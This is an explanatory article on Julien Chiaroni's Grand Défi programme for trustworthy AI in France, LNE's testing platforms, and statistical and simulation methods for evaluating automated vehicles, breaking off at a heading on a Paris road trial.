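# Julien Chiaroni on testing and certifying AI, and the role of France's national metrology laboratory (LNE)

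## Chiaroni, the Grand Défi and LNE

Julien Chiaroni is a French engineer who directed the Grand Défi, a state programme to make systems based on artificial intelligence (AI) secure, reliable and, where an application requires it, certifiable. By 2021 a European Commission expert group, the University of Montréal and others had published principles for responsible AI. In *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, Chiaroni (2021) called principles such as robustness or the absence of bias essential, but his central claim was that their application in the actual system has to be "démontrée et prouvée" (demonstrated and proved), as other industries had already managed. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public laboratory for measurement, testing and certification, was responsible for part of the practical testing.

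His reasons start from deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI. A deep-learning system derives its behaviour from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Chiaroni wrote that users therefore generally do not know how the system works, and designers do not know how to guarantee that it works properly. This matters much more in an automated vehicle, a piloting aid, a diagnostic tool or an industrial controller, where one wrong decision can injure people, than in a system that recommends films. He wanted guarantees for these critical applications, and certification for those that need it. He also insisted on examining the whole system (data, algorithm and electronics, in their context of use) rather than the algorithm alone.

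He divided the task into the same three parts as the Grand Défi: designing such systems safely, evaluating them well enough to vouch for their behaviour, and writing the standards that certification will eventually need.

### The post and the money

Chiaroni held his post at the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the government office that oversees the state's large investment programmes. The Conseil de l'innovation (2019), a council of six ministers and six outside experts, chose the challenge's subject in July 2018 and presented him as director in April 2019. It had approved the choice of directors for its two AI challenges on 13 December 2018, according to the Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances' *Conclusions de la réunion du Conseil de l'innovation* (2018). The other challenge dealt with medical diagnosis.

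Chiaroni came from CEA-List, the digital technology institute of France's atomic energy commission, where he directed strategy and programmes and set up partnerships with industry, many of them on trust in AI. Before that he had coordinated the national research agency's nanoscience programme, which had €35–40 million a year, and served as scientific attaché at the French consulate in Hong Kong and Macao. His experience was more in running research programmes than in metrology, the science of measurement.

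The government modelled the Grands Défis on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and gave each director very wide autonomy. Directors defined the lines of research, chose how to finance them, led the selected teams and worked with ministries to remove regulatory obstacles. But the national audit office, in the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), found that both AI challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that there were then gaps in the tracking of money and results. The auditors do not say when Chiaroni left. He signed his March 2021 article as director, and *Julien Chiaroni*, the news site ActuIA's list of articles about him, includes a July 2022 interview with him and Arno Pons about a report on trust in AI from the think tank Digital New Deal.

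The money came from the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie (Innovation and Industry Fund), which the state created in January 2018 with an endowment of €10 billion. About €1.6 billion of this came from selling holdings in Engie and Renault, and about €8.4 billion was in EDF and Thales shares. The state planned to spend only the yield, which it expected to be 2.5%, or €250 million a year. About €120 million of that was for all the Grands Défis together, and the rest was for deep-technology start-ups, microelectronics and batteries. In late 2018 the economy ministry expected each Grand Défi to receive around €30 million.

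A year later the Conseil de l'innovation (2019) published a plan for Chiaroni's programme. The council planned to spend about €45 million over four years on design tools. For evaluation, it wanted two or even three projects that would anticipate or create the future "certificateurs" (certifiers) for applications with a large social and economic impact. It budgeted only for the one already under way, on autonomous mobility, which was to get about €10 million over three years. It gave no budget for the standards project.

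These figures are planned budgets, and the gaps that the Cour des comptes found make it hard to say what each part finally cost. Although Chiaroni, the programme's director, asked for proof, the planned budget for tools to build AI systems, which combined public and private money, was over four times that of the first project for evaluating them. He expected well-equipped design to produce evidence too, and so reduce the number of tests a system needs before approval, which would narrow the gap. But the auditors credit the programme with three actions, one each for design, evaluation and standards, and the further evaluation projects are not among them.

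### Confiance.ai, PRISSMA and AFNOR

Confiance.ai handled the design part. IRT SystemX, a technological research institute at Saclay near Paris, led the programme, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai*. The council had planned for it to start in early 2020, but it began in January 2021. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) lists nine founding companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research organisations (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and SystemX). Of the €45 million, €15 million was private investment and the remaining €30 million was public money, as much as the ministry had once expected a whole Grand Défi to receive.

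The partners were to build software tools for designing, qualifying and deploying AI in industrial products. Such tools help an engineer, for instance, to assemble a database that represents the conditions of use or to verify an algorithm before it goes into a machine. Confiance.ai published a white paper on trustworthy AI in critical systems in October 2022 and, by the auditors' count, put more than a hundred software components online, at varying levels of maturity. A buyer cannot judge from that count whether any particular system built with the components is safe, so the evaluation part had to address that question.

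That part became PRISSMA, a research platform for the safety and security of automated road transport. The sector proposed it in response to a call from the Grand Défi and the ecology ministry. Work began on 20 October 2021 at the UTAC test centre in Linas-Montlhéry, with the transport minister present, according to PRISSMA's *Research and Investment Platform for the Safety and Security of Autonomous Mobility*. Some twenty partners took part, including Université Gustave Eiffel, the Paris transport operator RATP, Valeo and Inria. According to PRISSMA, they chose passenger shuttles because they could build on an existing approval strategy, and delivery robots ("droids") because they had to create one. They considered the vehicle together with the road infrastructure and remote supervision, in line with Chiaroni's insistence on whole systems.

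In May 2021, the state mandated AFNOR, the French standardisation association, to create the standards that would accompany tools and processes for certifying critical AI systems. AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations and specialists that summer and drew up a roadmap, which its *IA* (2025) summarises. The first line of work is to set a definition, technical requirements, metrics and checks for each of security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness. Chiaroni had asked for this move from principles to tests. Two laboratories cannot compare their findings on robustness until they agree on what the word means and how to measure it. The roadmap also covers the competence of certification bodies, simulation with synthetic data, risk management, and people's ability to take back control at critical moments.

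AFNOR quotes Chiaroni in support of this work. He linked public acceptance of AI to trust and usefulness, described standardisation as a way to support the sector, and valued the market at stake at €50 billion. Government documents also show a commercial motive. The economy ministry cited a study by the consultancy EY estimating that €52 billion of the €80 billion in private AI investment across nine industries in 2021 went to applications that require trust.

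In November 2021 the government announced a further €80 million of public money to extend the Grand Défi. It wanted to test Confiance.ai's solutions in real conditions, open testing platforms to companies of all kinds and build an industrial partnership with Germany, in anticipation of the European Union's regulation on AI. It is unclear how much of this happened. The Cour des comptes found that the state budgeted a third less for the whole second phase of its AI strategy than it had first announced, and had paid out only 35% of that reduced sum by mid-2025. Some of the work continued under other names. IRT SystemX's *Chapitre IA de confiance* (2025) describes the institute's part in French, European and international standards committees and in the AI Trust Alliance.

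### What LNE does

LNE has measured AI performance for longer than the Grand Défi existed. LNE (2025) reports more than fifteen years of AI metrology and over 1,500 evaluations of language-processing, image-processing and robotics systems. Agnes Delaborde, who heads its AI evaluation department, manages fifteen engineers and PhDs, according to her biography from a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI, 2025).

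LNE both tests and certifies, and the vehicles in PRISSMA also need the state's approval. These three activities are called evaluation, certification and homologation. To evaluate a car's brakes, for example, an engineer brakes from a set speed, on a dry surface and with a stated load, and measures the stopping distance. Evaluation produces a figure that another laboratory can reproduce under the same conditions, but it does not determine whether the brakes are good enough. In certification, an independent body compares the figure with a published requirement and states in writing that the brakes meet it. In homologation, a public authority examines much more than the brakes and officially approves that model of car before anyone may put it into service. A certifier can also examine how the manufacturer designs, checks and maintains its products. This is called process certification, and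 it is the kind LNE offers for AI.

When the Grand Défi began, AI had no agreed measures or required results comparable to the maximum stopping distance for brakes, so the programme's evaluation and standards parts depended on each other. Chiaroni named the choice of metrics and the number of tests as the two central questions.

### LNE's place in the programme

Only some of LNE's work on AI belonged to the Grand Défi.

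| LNE activity | Framework | Start or funding |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in Confiance.ai | Grand Défi, design tools | Joined in 2021 |
| Leader of three of PRISSMA's eight work packages | Grand Défi, evaluation | Project began in October 2021 |
| LEIA, a platform for testing AI | Outside the Grand Défi | Grant from the France Relance recovery plan |
| Certificate for AI development processes | Outside the Grand Défi | LNE's own initiative |
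| Member of INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Outside the Grand Défi | Since 31 January 2025 |

LNE was a partner in Confiance.ai but not a founder. In November 2021, the economy ministry named LNE and the aerospace laboratory ONERA as the two public institutions that would contribute. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2021* reports that twenty initial components or methods were evaluated within Confiance.ai that year, but does not claim that LNE evaluated them. Chiaroni thanked the Confiance.ai consortium at the end of his March 2021 article but did not mention LNE.

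LNE's role in PRISSMA was larger and closer to its usual work. In one of its three work packages, it had to define a general protocol for evaluating how an automated vehicle performs its functions. In another, it had to determine how much of the homologation procedure could rely on computer simulation and how to certify the quality of simulated tests. In the third, it had to determine which trials on tracks and test benches the procedure should include. Together, these cover much of what an authority would need to know before relying on test results. The state remains responsible for the approval, and PRISSMA's task was to propose a scheme for it.

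LNE planned to use its Laboratoire d'évaluation de l'intelligence artificielle (LEIA) for PRISSMA's tests, but the platform's funding came from outside the Grand Défi. France Relance, the state's recovery plan, gave LNE €390,000 for LEIA 2, the part of the platform that mixes simulated and physical testing. LNE put this at nearly half of the investment that the whole platform required, which implies a total of around €800,000, less than a fiftieth of the budget for Confiance.ai. LNE also intended LEIA for uses well beyond road transport, such as robots that assist people at home. DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024) reports that LNE had opened a laboratory named LEIA Immersion by late May 2024.

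INESIA came later still and has a wider remit that includes national security. It brings LNE together with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a state office of experts on digital regulation. The secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, and the government created no new legal entity for it.

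## Deciding what to measure and how much testing is enough

Chiaroni set out his view of evaluation in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, a paper he wrote alone and published in the journal *Enjeux numériques* in March 2021. He starts with what to test, then lists the properties a trustworthy system needs, and then asks how to show that a system has them, a question he answers only in part.

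### What to test

Chiaroni thinks the whole system should be tested, not just the algorithm. The system includes its data, because changing the training data changes what the system does. One product can also combine several kinds of algorithm. In a decision aid, for example, a learning algorithm may extract rules from a large database, and a separate rule engine may then apply them. An assessor who tests only the learning algorithm will miss any fault in the rule engine.

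Chiaroni also wanted assessors to qualify the context in which a product operates. A pedestrian detector, for example, may work well on recorded video but fail in a shuttle whose camera sits lower or whose processor responds more slowly. Because the context can change, he wanted assessors to consider the product's whole life cycle. He noted that such a change need not affect how the system works, but he gave no rule for deciding which changes call for new tests.

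### What to require

Chiaroni sorted the requirements into three groups, which he acknowledged overlap. He put ethics and fundamental rights under "responsible", giving the example of an algorithm that discriminates against a group of people. He put the technical properties under "reliable and explainable (or auditable)". The third group, "certification", covers conformity with specific requirements, with strictness depending on how critical the application is. He pointed to the European Commission's two criteria for high-risk uses, the sector and the danger to people and property, as a guide to which applications need certification.

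His definitions of the technical properties are short. The checks in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from his article.

| Property | Chiaroni's definition | Possible check on an automated shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Ability to give correct answers, even in unknown situations or under attack | Does it recognise a stop sign with stickers on it? |
| Controllability | Guarantee that the system does what people expect of it and nothing else, and stays within its domain of use | Does a shuttle meant for dry roads stay in the depot when it snows? |
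| Explainability | Ability to inform users or designers of its properties, its limits and the reasons for its decisions | Can a remote operator learn why it stopped? |
| Auditability | Possibility of understanding and correcting a wrong decision after the event | Can investigators find out why it did not brake? |

Reliability, in his usage, is the broader property that includes robustness and controllability.

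He also remarked that evidence of reliability, robustness, reproducibility and security partly explains a system by providing information about it. This is a weaker sense of "explain" than the one in his definition. Suppose tests show that a shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 50 at dusk and one in 5,000 at noon. The operator now knows an important limit of the system and can keep the shuttle in the depot at dusk. But an investigator cannot learn from these figures why the detector missed a particular pedestrian, so test results cannot replace auditability.

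### Choosing metrics

Chiaroni asked which metrics were best suited to evaluating AI, but he proposed none and gave no scale for explainability. In *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, a 2021 chapter for the OECD, Guillaume Avrin described a metric as a formula that typically gives the distance between the system's output and a reference. The reference comes from human experts or measuring instruments. Avrin headed LNE's AI evaluation department at the time and later became France's national coordinator for AI, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin*.

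LNE has evaluated weeding robots in this way. Suppose experts find 100 weeds in a plot, and the robot marks 90 plants, of which 80 are weeds. Its precision, the share of marked plants that are weeds, is 89%. Its recall, the share of weeds it marked, is 80%. A farmer with a valuable crop will care more about precision, because the robot may destroy every plant it marks by mistake. Anyone can recalculate both figures, but someone who knows how the robot will be used has to decide which matters.

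Avrin also wanted separate scores for single functions, such as obstacle detection, and for complete tasks. Components that work well alone may work badly together, which supports Chiaroni's case for testing the whole system. But designers can't tell from a score for the whole robot which component to improve, so they need both kinds of score.

To make scores reproducible, Avrin asked for a written plan that fixes the tasks, the characteristics to measure, the metrics, the test data or environment, and the tools. Evaluators withhold the test data from developers before the test so that nobody can tune a system to it, then publish the data with the results. Outdoor trials are never completely repeatable because clouds and rain change, so evaluators compare systems only within set limits on the conditions. LNE coordinated METRICS, a European project with seventeen partners from eight countries,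 to develop a controlled and reproducible protocol for autonomous robots that would also suit other fields.

In an interview with ActuIA, Avrin called this "soft" metrology and said it focused more on robustness than on performance. It still lacks much of what ordinary metrology relies on. An error rate in pedestrian detection, for example, can't be traced back to a reference standard the way a laboratory's ruler can be traced to the definition of the metre. Delaborde, the head of LNE's AI evaluation department, asked which units, reference methods and reference values AI evaluation should use in *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, a set of slides that cites work from 2025. She also listed the factors that contribute to measurement uncertainty as an open question. So at least four years after Chiaroni's article, she did not consider his question about metrics settled.

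### Measuring robustness and explainability

Chiaroni's definition of robustness covers both unfamiliar situations and deliberate attacks, but Avrin told ActuIA that he preferred to separate the two. He said that training on altered or disturbed data makes a system more robust to realistic variations such as bad weather, but that resistance to attacks seems to depend mainly on other protection, including cybersecurity. Overall, he had seen no real improvement against attacks. A buyer could not see this difference from a single robustness score.

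Measurement is difficult even without an attacker. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) wrote that measuring the robustness of models that predict how road users will move "remains an ad hoc exercise". They used about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's driving data. In one experiment, they set aside the scenarios with the most road users irrelevant to the car's decision, removed those road users, and tested five models on the result. Ideally, the removal would not change the predictions. But the average error in the predicted final position was 21% higher than on the familiar scenarios, compared with 0.6% when the researchers split the data at random. The collision rate, another error measure, fell by 22%, perhaps because fewer road users were left to collide with.

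The ranking of the models also depended on the score. Wayformer did best when compared with a simple baseline, while MTR's own performance dropped least under the change. An assessor can therefore measure robustness to a stated change in conditions, but the requirement has to name both the change and the score.

Methods for measuring explainability are less developed. In 2021 Avrin told ActuIA that explainability was difficult to assess objectively because there was no reference system and there were no tools to quantify it. In *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, Avrin (2023) expected scientific methods to provide reliable, quantitative results on explainability as well as on performance and robustness. Research from 2026 supports that expectation only for narrower questions.

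One such question is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who has a low income and high debts, either of which would have been enough for a refusal. The explanation names only the income. In one accepted test, the assessor keeps the named factor, removes everything else and checks whether the model still refuses. It does, so the explanation scores well. In another, the assessor removes only the named factor and checks whether the model stops refusing. The model still refuses because of the debts, so the same explanation scores badly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

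In their view, faithfulness can be measured definitively once it is clear what an explanation claims about the model. The general requirement doesn't specify that claim, so it has to be based on the explanation's intended use. For instance, if a refusal notice should help applicants improve their position, it is a poor notice if it leaves out their debts. Choosing a metric because others use it is risky. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that interpret documents, found that two of its faithfulness metrics did not correlate with the others at all.

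Chiaroni wanted the system to inform its users, so its explanations must be understandable to a shuttle operator as well as faithful. An assessor would have to test comprehension with operators.

### Which cases to test

Chiaroni wrote that assessors who evaluate an AI system on a database may only be judging the quality of a function the system learned statistically. The result then depends heavily on the database. He asked whether the data represent real use, whether they cover the domain of use, and whether some cases appear too often and so bias the system.

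Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the mix of test data matters, using the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure is 90.7%. Both testers covered the whole domain and made no errors, but their test data did not match the proportions of cats and dogs that the system would meet in service.

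Avrin told ActuIA that evaluators should list the factors that influence performance, such as weather, light and temperature, and then calculate how much of the domain the data cover. Five factors with four levels each already give 1,024 combinations, so good coverage is hard to achieve. Testers of ordinary machines can often measure a few points and estimate what happens in between, but Avrin warned in his OECD chapter that this does not work for AI, whose behaviour can change abruptly from one point to the next. He said this is why a driving test of less than an hour is enough for a person but not for an automated vehicle.

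Wiesbrock's solution is to describe the domain of use systematically and give each condition a probability. Testers can then draw cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many they need. However, a realistic sample contains very few of the rare situations that may be the most dangerous. If fog occurs on 1% of journeys, 300 representative tests will include about three in fog. Testers can run many more fog tests, report them separately, and weight the results by how often fog occurs when calculating the overall rate, but this requires knowing how common fog is where the vehicle will operate.

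### How many tests are enough

Chiaroni's other central question was how to run enough tests. In the published English version, *Building trust*, the translator added the question "What is 'enough'?" Chiaroni gave no number, but basic statistics provides a minimum. The example that follows is not his or LNE's.

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and a tester runs n independent tests that represent real use. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is very close to 3/n when p is small. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

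About 300 tests without a failure thus support the claim "below 1%", and about 300,000 support "below 1 in 100,000". At one physical trial every ten minutes, day and night, 300 tests take about two days and 300,000 take almost six years. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so "below 1%" requires around 475 tests. The tester also cannot keep restarting after failures until a series has none, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

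Test results support a claim about overall failure rate only if the tests cover the conditions the system will face. Suppose all 300 tests took place on dry roads, but the vehicle will spend 10% of its time in rain. The tests support "below 1%" only for dry roads. If the system fails one time in five in the rain, its overall failure rate is at least 2%, twice the claimed limit, and another 300,000 tests on dry roads would not reveal the problem. Repetition also weakens the evidence. If the 300 tests are images from ten short videos, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

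Real driving data seldom meet these conditions fully. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that successive decisions by a vehicle's software are at best approximately independent. They also show that records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For instance, a log may show that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it gave a false alarm or missed a danger. Even counting failures takes judgement, because when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

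Testers can also decide during testing when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method in which they keep updating an upper limit on the probability of a failure unlike any they have seen, and stop once it falls below a threshold. The limit stays valid however often they check it. But a system could pass this test and still fail often in ways that are already known. The simplest form of the method also requires independent test cases from one fixed distribution, so it gives no protection against conditions the testers left out, such as rain.

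### Needing fewer tests, and simulating them

Chiaroni suggested two ways to make the task manageable. One was to collect as much evidence as possible during design, so that qualification or certification would need fewer tests. For example, he cited 2018 work by Zhang and colleagues on proving mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. Such a proof covers every change within the stated limit, which no finite number of trials can do, but it applies only around the inputs the engineers examined.

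Less conclusive evidence can also reduce the number of tests needed, if the assessor is willing to start with some confidence in the system. Salako and Muhammad use a cautious form of this reasoning, which combines prior evidence with operating data. As a much simpler illustration, suppose the design evidence justifies 90% confidence that a detector practically never fails, and leaves a 10% chance that it fails at least 1% of the time. After 75 tests without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the detector practically never fails. Without the design evidence, the assessor would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The reduction depends entirely on the 90% figure, though, and the developer who supplies the design evidence has an interest in making it high. Chiaroni's argument is sound if an independent assessor can check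 that evidence, but otherwise the assessor is relying on the developer's own confidence in place of the missing tests.

He also suggested using simulation much more, with scenarios that represent the domain of use and its possible changes. A computer can run 300,000 scenarios far faster than a test track can. But the 3/n calculation then gives an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate on the road may differ. Chiaroni wrote that before a regulator could accept simulation as proof, somebody would have to qualify the tools and models and make the tests reproducible. Reproducibility alone is not enough, because a simulator that renders fog incorrectly will do so every time.

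Chiaroni proposed three ways to validate simulated results: defining requirements, feeding in real data, and running comparable real-world trials. Real trials matter most where the simulator is likely to be wrong. If a detector finds a pedestrian in simulated fog but misses one at the same distance in real fog, the assessor can no longer rely on any of the simulated fog tests, however many there were. He did not specify how closely simulated and real results must agree, and Delaborde's slides still include the question of how to calibrate a simulated test bench.

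## Testing a system in simulation, on test tracks and on the road

Chiaroni wanted far more simulation, provided somebody checked the simulators against reality. LNE and its partners in PRISSMA tried to do this between 2021 and 2024. LNE built a laboratory that can test a robot or camera in a computer model, in front of a projected scene or among physical obstacles. PRISSMA's partners developed a procedure for automated road transport that starts with a description of the service and leads to trials on public roads.

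### LNE's three platforms

LNE first numbered the three platforms of its LEIA laboratory and later named them LEIA Simulation, LEIA Immersion and LEIA Action.

LEIA Simulation is entirely software, so engineers can change the weather, the light or a pedestrian's coat and rerun the same scene. In LNE's *L'évaluation des robots à base d'IA, accélérateur de la filière robotique*, a project head at the laboratory says that virtual tests are reproducible and easier to carry out, but that robots obviously need physical tests too. A software test leaves out the lens, the cables and the delay between camera and processor unless somebody has modelled them.

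LEIA Immersion tests a real device in a projected virtual scene. LNE planned a room 9 metres square and 7 metres high, with a 360° projection on a screen 6 metres in diameter and 4.2 metres high. The screen now covers 300°, according to *LE.IA Immersion*, a page from agrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities for farm and food technology. When a robot moves, an instrumented conveyor belt and motion-capture cameras measure the movement. The simulator then moves the robot's digital twin by the same amount and updates the projected scene. If a robot's arm reaches for a projected object, engineers can check the arm's direction, speed and safety distance, as DirectIndustry's *Evaluating AI* explains. Projection works only for cameras. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, would measure the distance to the screen rather than to the projected objects, so the simulator can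 replace a sensor's output with virtual data.

LNE expected this room to offer the best compromise between the exhaustiveness of simulation and the realism of physical tests. It is less exhaustive than simulation because a one-minute scene takes a minute to test, however fast the computer is, and less realistic than physical tests because the camera films a screen, which can't reproduce the full range of brightness in a street.

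LEIA Action is for physical tests. agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Action* lists a climate chamber, tracking cameras, and modules with rough terrain, mazes, handles and valves, based on standards from the American institute NIST. Staff have to build and reset these real obstacles, so physical tests can cover far fewer situations than simulation. The device being tested also has to fit in the building. agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments* gives a duration of three to twelve months for the whole service.

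According to *Une plateforme inédite pour l'évaluation de l'intelligence artificielle*, an article in the trade magazine Contrôles Essais Mesures, LEIA was to cost €785,000 in total. The state's €390,000 grant covered nearly half. LNE planned to complete the hybrid room in 2022, but according to DirectIndustry (2024) it did not open until 14 May 2024, just after PRISSMA had ended. LEIA Simulation had been in service since 2023, while LEIA Action was still under development. By mid-2026 agrifoodTEF was offering LEIA Action to companies too, so all three platforms were in service.

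### Describing the service and its scenarios

According to its reports, PRISSMA ran from April 2021, six months before its public launch, to April 2024. LNE led the work packages on the general evaluation protocol, simulation, and tests in controlled environments. In September 2024, the partners published the resulting method in *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes*, a white paper by Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues. The method has four steps, followed by a check on maintenance.

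The evaluation starts with a description of the service. The manufacturer or customer supplies the domain of use, the components and the sensor layout. The evaluation team proposes the scenarios, the data to record, the metrics and the thresholds for passing. If the manufacturer chose the scenarios, it could leave out the ones its vehicle fails.

The partners use the same vocabulary to describe the vehicle's domain of use and the conditions on its actual route. This vocabulary covers the road layout, the surroundings, weather and light, traffic, digital infrastructure, and operating limits such as speed. If a shuttle can handle only dry roads and the route is often wet, the partners can spot the mismatch before anyone drives. They also divide each route into sections on which the same scenarios can occur. They tried this on a 2.4 km circuit and on 3.5 km of dense Paris streets.

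In one scenario, the automated vehicle turns at a junction on a green light. A truck giving way there hides a cyclist, who rides out without stopping. The evaluators first describe the situation in words, then give a range for each variable, such as an illustrative 10 to 25 km/h for the cyclist's speed, and finally fix every value to obtain one test. They also write down what the vehicle should do. They use a library of such scenarios to record which combinations they have tested, and whether in simulation, on a track or on the road.

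For single manoeuvres, the partners took their thresholds from the European Union's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems. Suppose the vehicle wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car that has priority. The time the car would need to reach the crossing point must be at least

v / (2β) + ρ

where v is the car's speed, β is a braking rate of 3 m/s² and ρ is a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. This is just enough for the other driver to react and stop with moderate braking. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, it comes to 3.8 seconds. An evaluator can therefore judge a single turn quite precisely, though the formula does not settle how many turns the vehicle must get right.

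### Comparing simulated fog with real fog

Under this method, engineers test the system on tracks and test benches before simulation. A driving robot can repeat a manoeuvre almost exactly while the site's sensors record it. Engineers then use the data to build and check the simulator. PRISSMA's partners also proposed testing with pseudo-random pedestrian crossings, dirty cameras and pedestrians of varied appearance, because a developer who knows the official tests in advance could train a system to pass them.

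Evaluators then simulate both ordinary scenarios and critical ones, such as near-accidents in bad weather, which are too rare to encounter reliably on a road or too dangerous to stage there. Arbaretier and colleagues also require scores for how faithful the simulator is. LNE and Cerema, a French public agency for transport and planning, examined how to produce such scores in an experiment, which Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues report in *Carrying out the second evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment*. The tests in that campaign with recorded dates took place between January and April 2024.

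Cerema has a hall where it can produce real fog. A camera there filmed 100 people, one at a time, as they walked around a small street scene with a parked car, trees and traffic signs. Each person did this twice in clear air, twice in medium fog with a visibility of 23 metres, and twice in dense fog with a visibility of 10, which made 600 videos. LNE recreated the scene in LEIA 1, its numerical simulator, and produced 216 videos with 36 virtual pedestrians. Cerema also added digital fog to its clear-air recordings. The team then used LEIA 2, the hybrid platform, to replay the real and the simulated videos in front of a real camera. The five sets add up to 2,032 videos, although the text of the report gives 2,432.

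The team ran the same widely used pedestrian detector, YOLOv3, on all of them. The detector's quality did not matter much because the team was testing the simulators. If a simulator is faithful, the detector should score about the same on its images as on the real ones. The score combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes.

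| Images | Clear air | Medium fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scene, real fog | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| LEIA 1 simulation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Real scene, digital fog | not applicable | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Real videos replayed in LEIA 2 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Simulated videos replayed in LEIA 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

LEIA 1 gave results close to reality in clear air and medium fog. In dense fog, the detector scored about 20% higher in the simulation than in the hall, and almost 50% higher when the simulated videos were shown on the LEIA 2 screen. These errors are dangerous because an assessor who relied on the simulated scores would overestimate the detector in the conditions where it is weakest. Digital fog had the opposite effect because it made the task too hard.

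The replay of the real videos failed completely, even in clear air. Piperno and colleagues blame the projection equipment, which differed from that used for the simulated videos and left parts of the picture too bright and others too dark. So adding a real camera made the test useless in this case, though it should have made it more realistic. The result reflects the equipment used in early 2024 and may not apply to the room that LNE opened in May.

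The team also measured the contrast of the images, which meteorologists use to define fog density. By this measure the failed replay was close to reality. Its contrast was 0.66 in clear air, against 0.76 in the hall, and 0.13 in dense fog, against 0.12. The LEIA 1 images were further off in fog, although the detector had scored almost normally on them in medium fog. Engineers therefore can't validate a simulator only by comparing physical properties of its images. They have to run an AI system on the images, and a simulator that works for one detector may not work for another, which the experiment couldn't check because it used only one.

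The choice of pedestrians also mattered. Official trials use a single standard dummy. When the team drew two people at random from the 42 who carried nothing that changed their outline, the score in medium fog typically varied by 17% from one draw to the next, compared with 6.5% when it drew ten. Carrying a large object, such as a cardboard box or an open umbrella, lowered the score in medium fog from 0.89 to 0.75. The fog levels were poorly chosen, because one was too easy and the other almost impossible. The detector starts to fail at a visibility somewhere between 10 and 23 metres, where the team had no data.

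The gap between simulation and reality extended beyond fog. Arbaretier and colleagues report that some systems performed exceptionally well in digital environments and then failed in real ones, but do not name the systems or give figures.

### Twenty runs that amounted to two

The white paper also lists small samples among the project's difficulties, because controlled tests are often too few for statistically significant conclusions. At UTAC, for example, engineers drove a prototype towards a car parked in a motorway's emergency lane. They varied the angle and position of the parked car, the speed, the prototype's risk setting and the cleanliness of its lidar. The prototype failed five of the ten reported trials. UTAC had chosen severe conditions close to the vehicle's limits, so this result does not estimate the failure rate in normal use. UTAC puts the success rate over all tests at more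 than 90%. It ran each combination only once. The only trial with mud on the lidar used a different risk setting from the comparable trial without mud, so it is weak evidence of the mud's effect.

Repeating a test more times does not always help. In February 2024, the research institute Inria tested an automated Renault Zoe on the Transpolis track and inserted virtual road users into its lidar data. The car reacted to them as if they were real, but they could not hit it. Inria recorded 124 runs. In one scenario, a virtual car approached quickly from behind, and the Zoe had to steer out of the way because braking would not help. It did so in ten of 20 runs.

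According to the list of runs in the annex, all ten runs on 15 February ended in a collision, and the Zoe avoided the other car in all ten on 16 February. If the ten collisions had been spread over the 20 runs by chance, they would have fallen on a single day about once in 92,000 times. The team had kept all its settings constant. It suspects that the Zoe tracked the other car's speed less accurately in the runs that ended in collisions, but this doesn't explain why it happened on one day only. Because the results split by day, the 20 runs are little better than two runs as evidence for a failure rate of 50%.

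Inria also compared virtual and physical pedestrians. When a virtual pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus, the list shows four collisions in 21 runs. With a real dummy, the safety driver braked in ten of 21 runs. Piperno and colleagues give a collision rate of 48% for the dummy, which matches these ten interventions, but nobody knows how often the car would have stopped by itself. With a virtual pedestrian, the driver can let the run continue to the end.

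### The road trial in Paris

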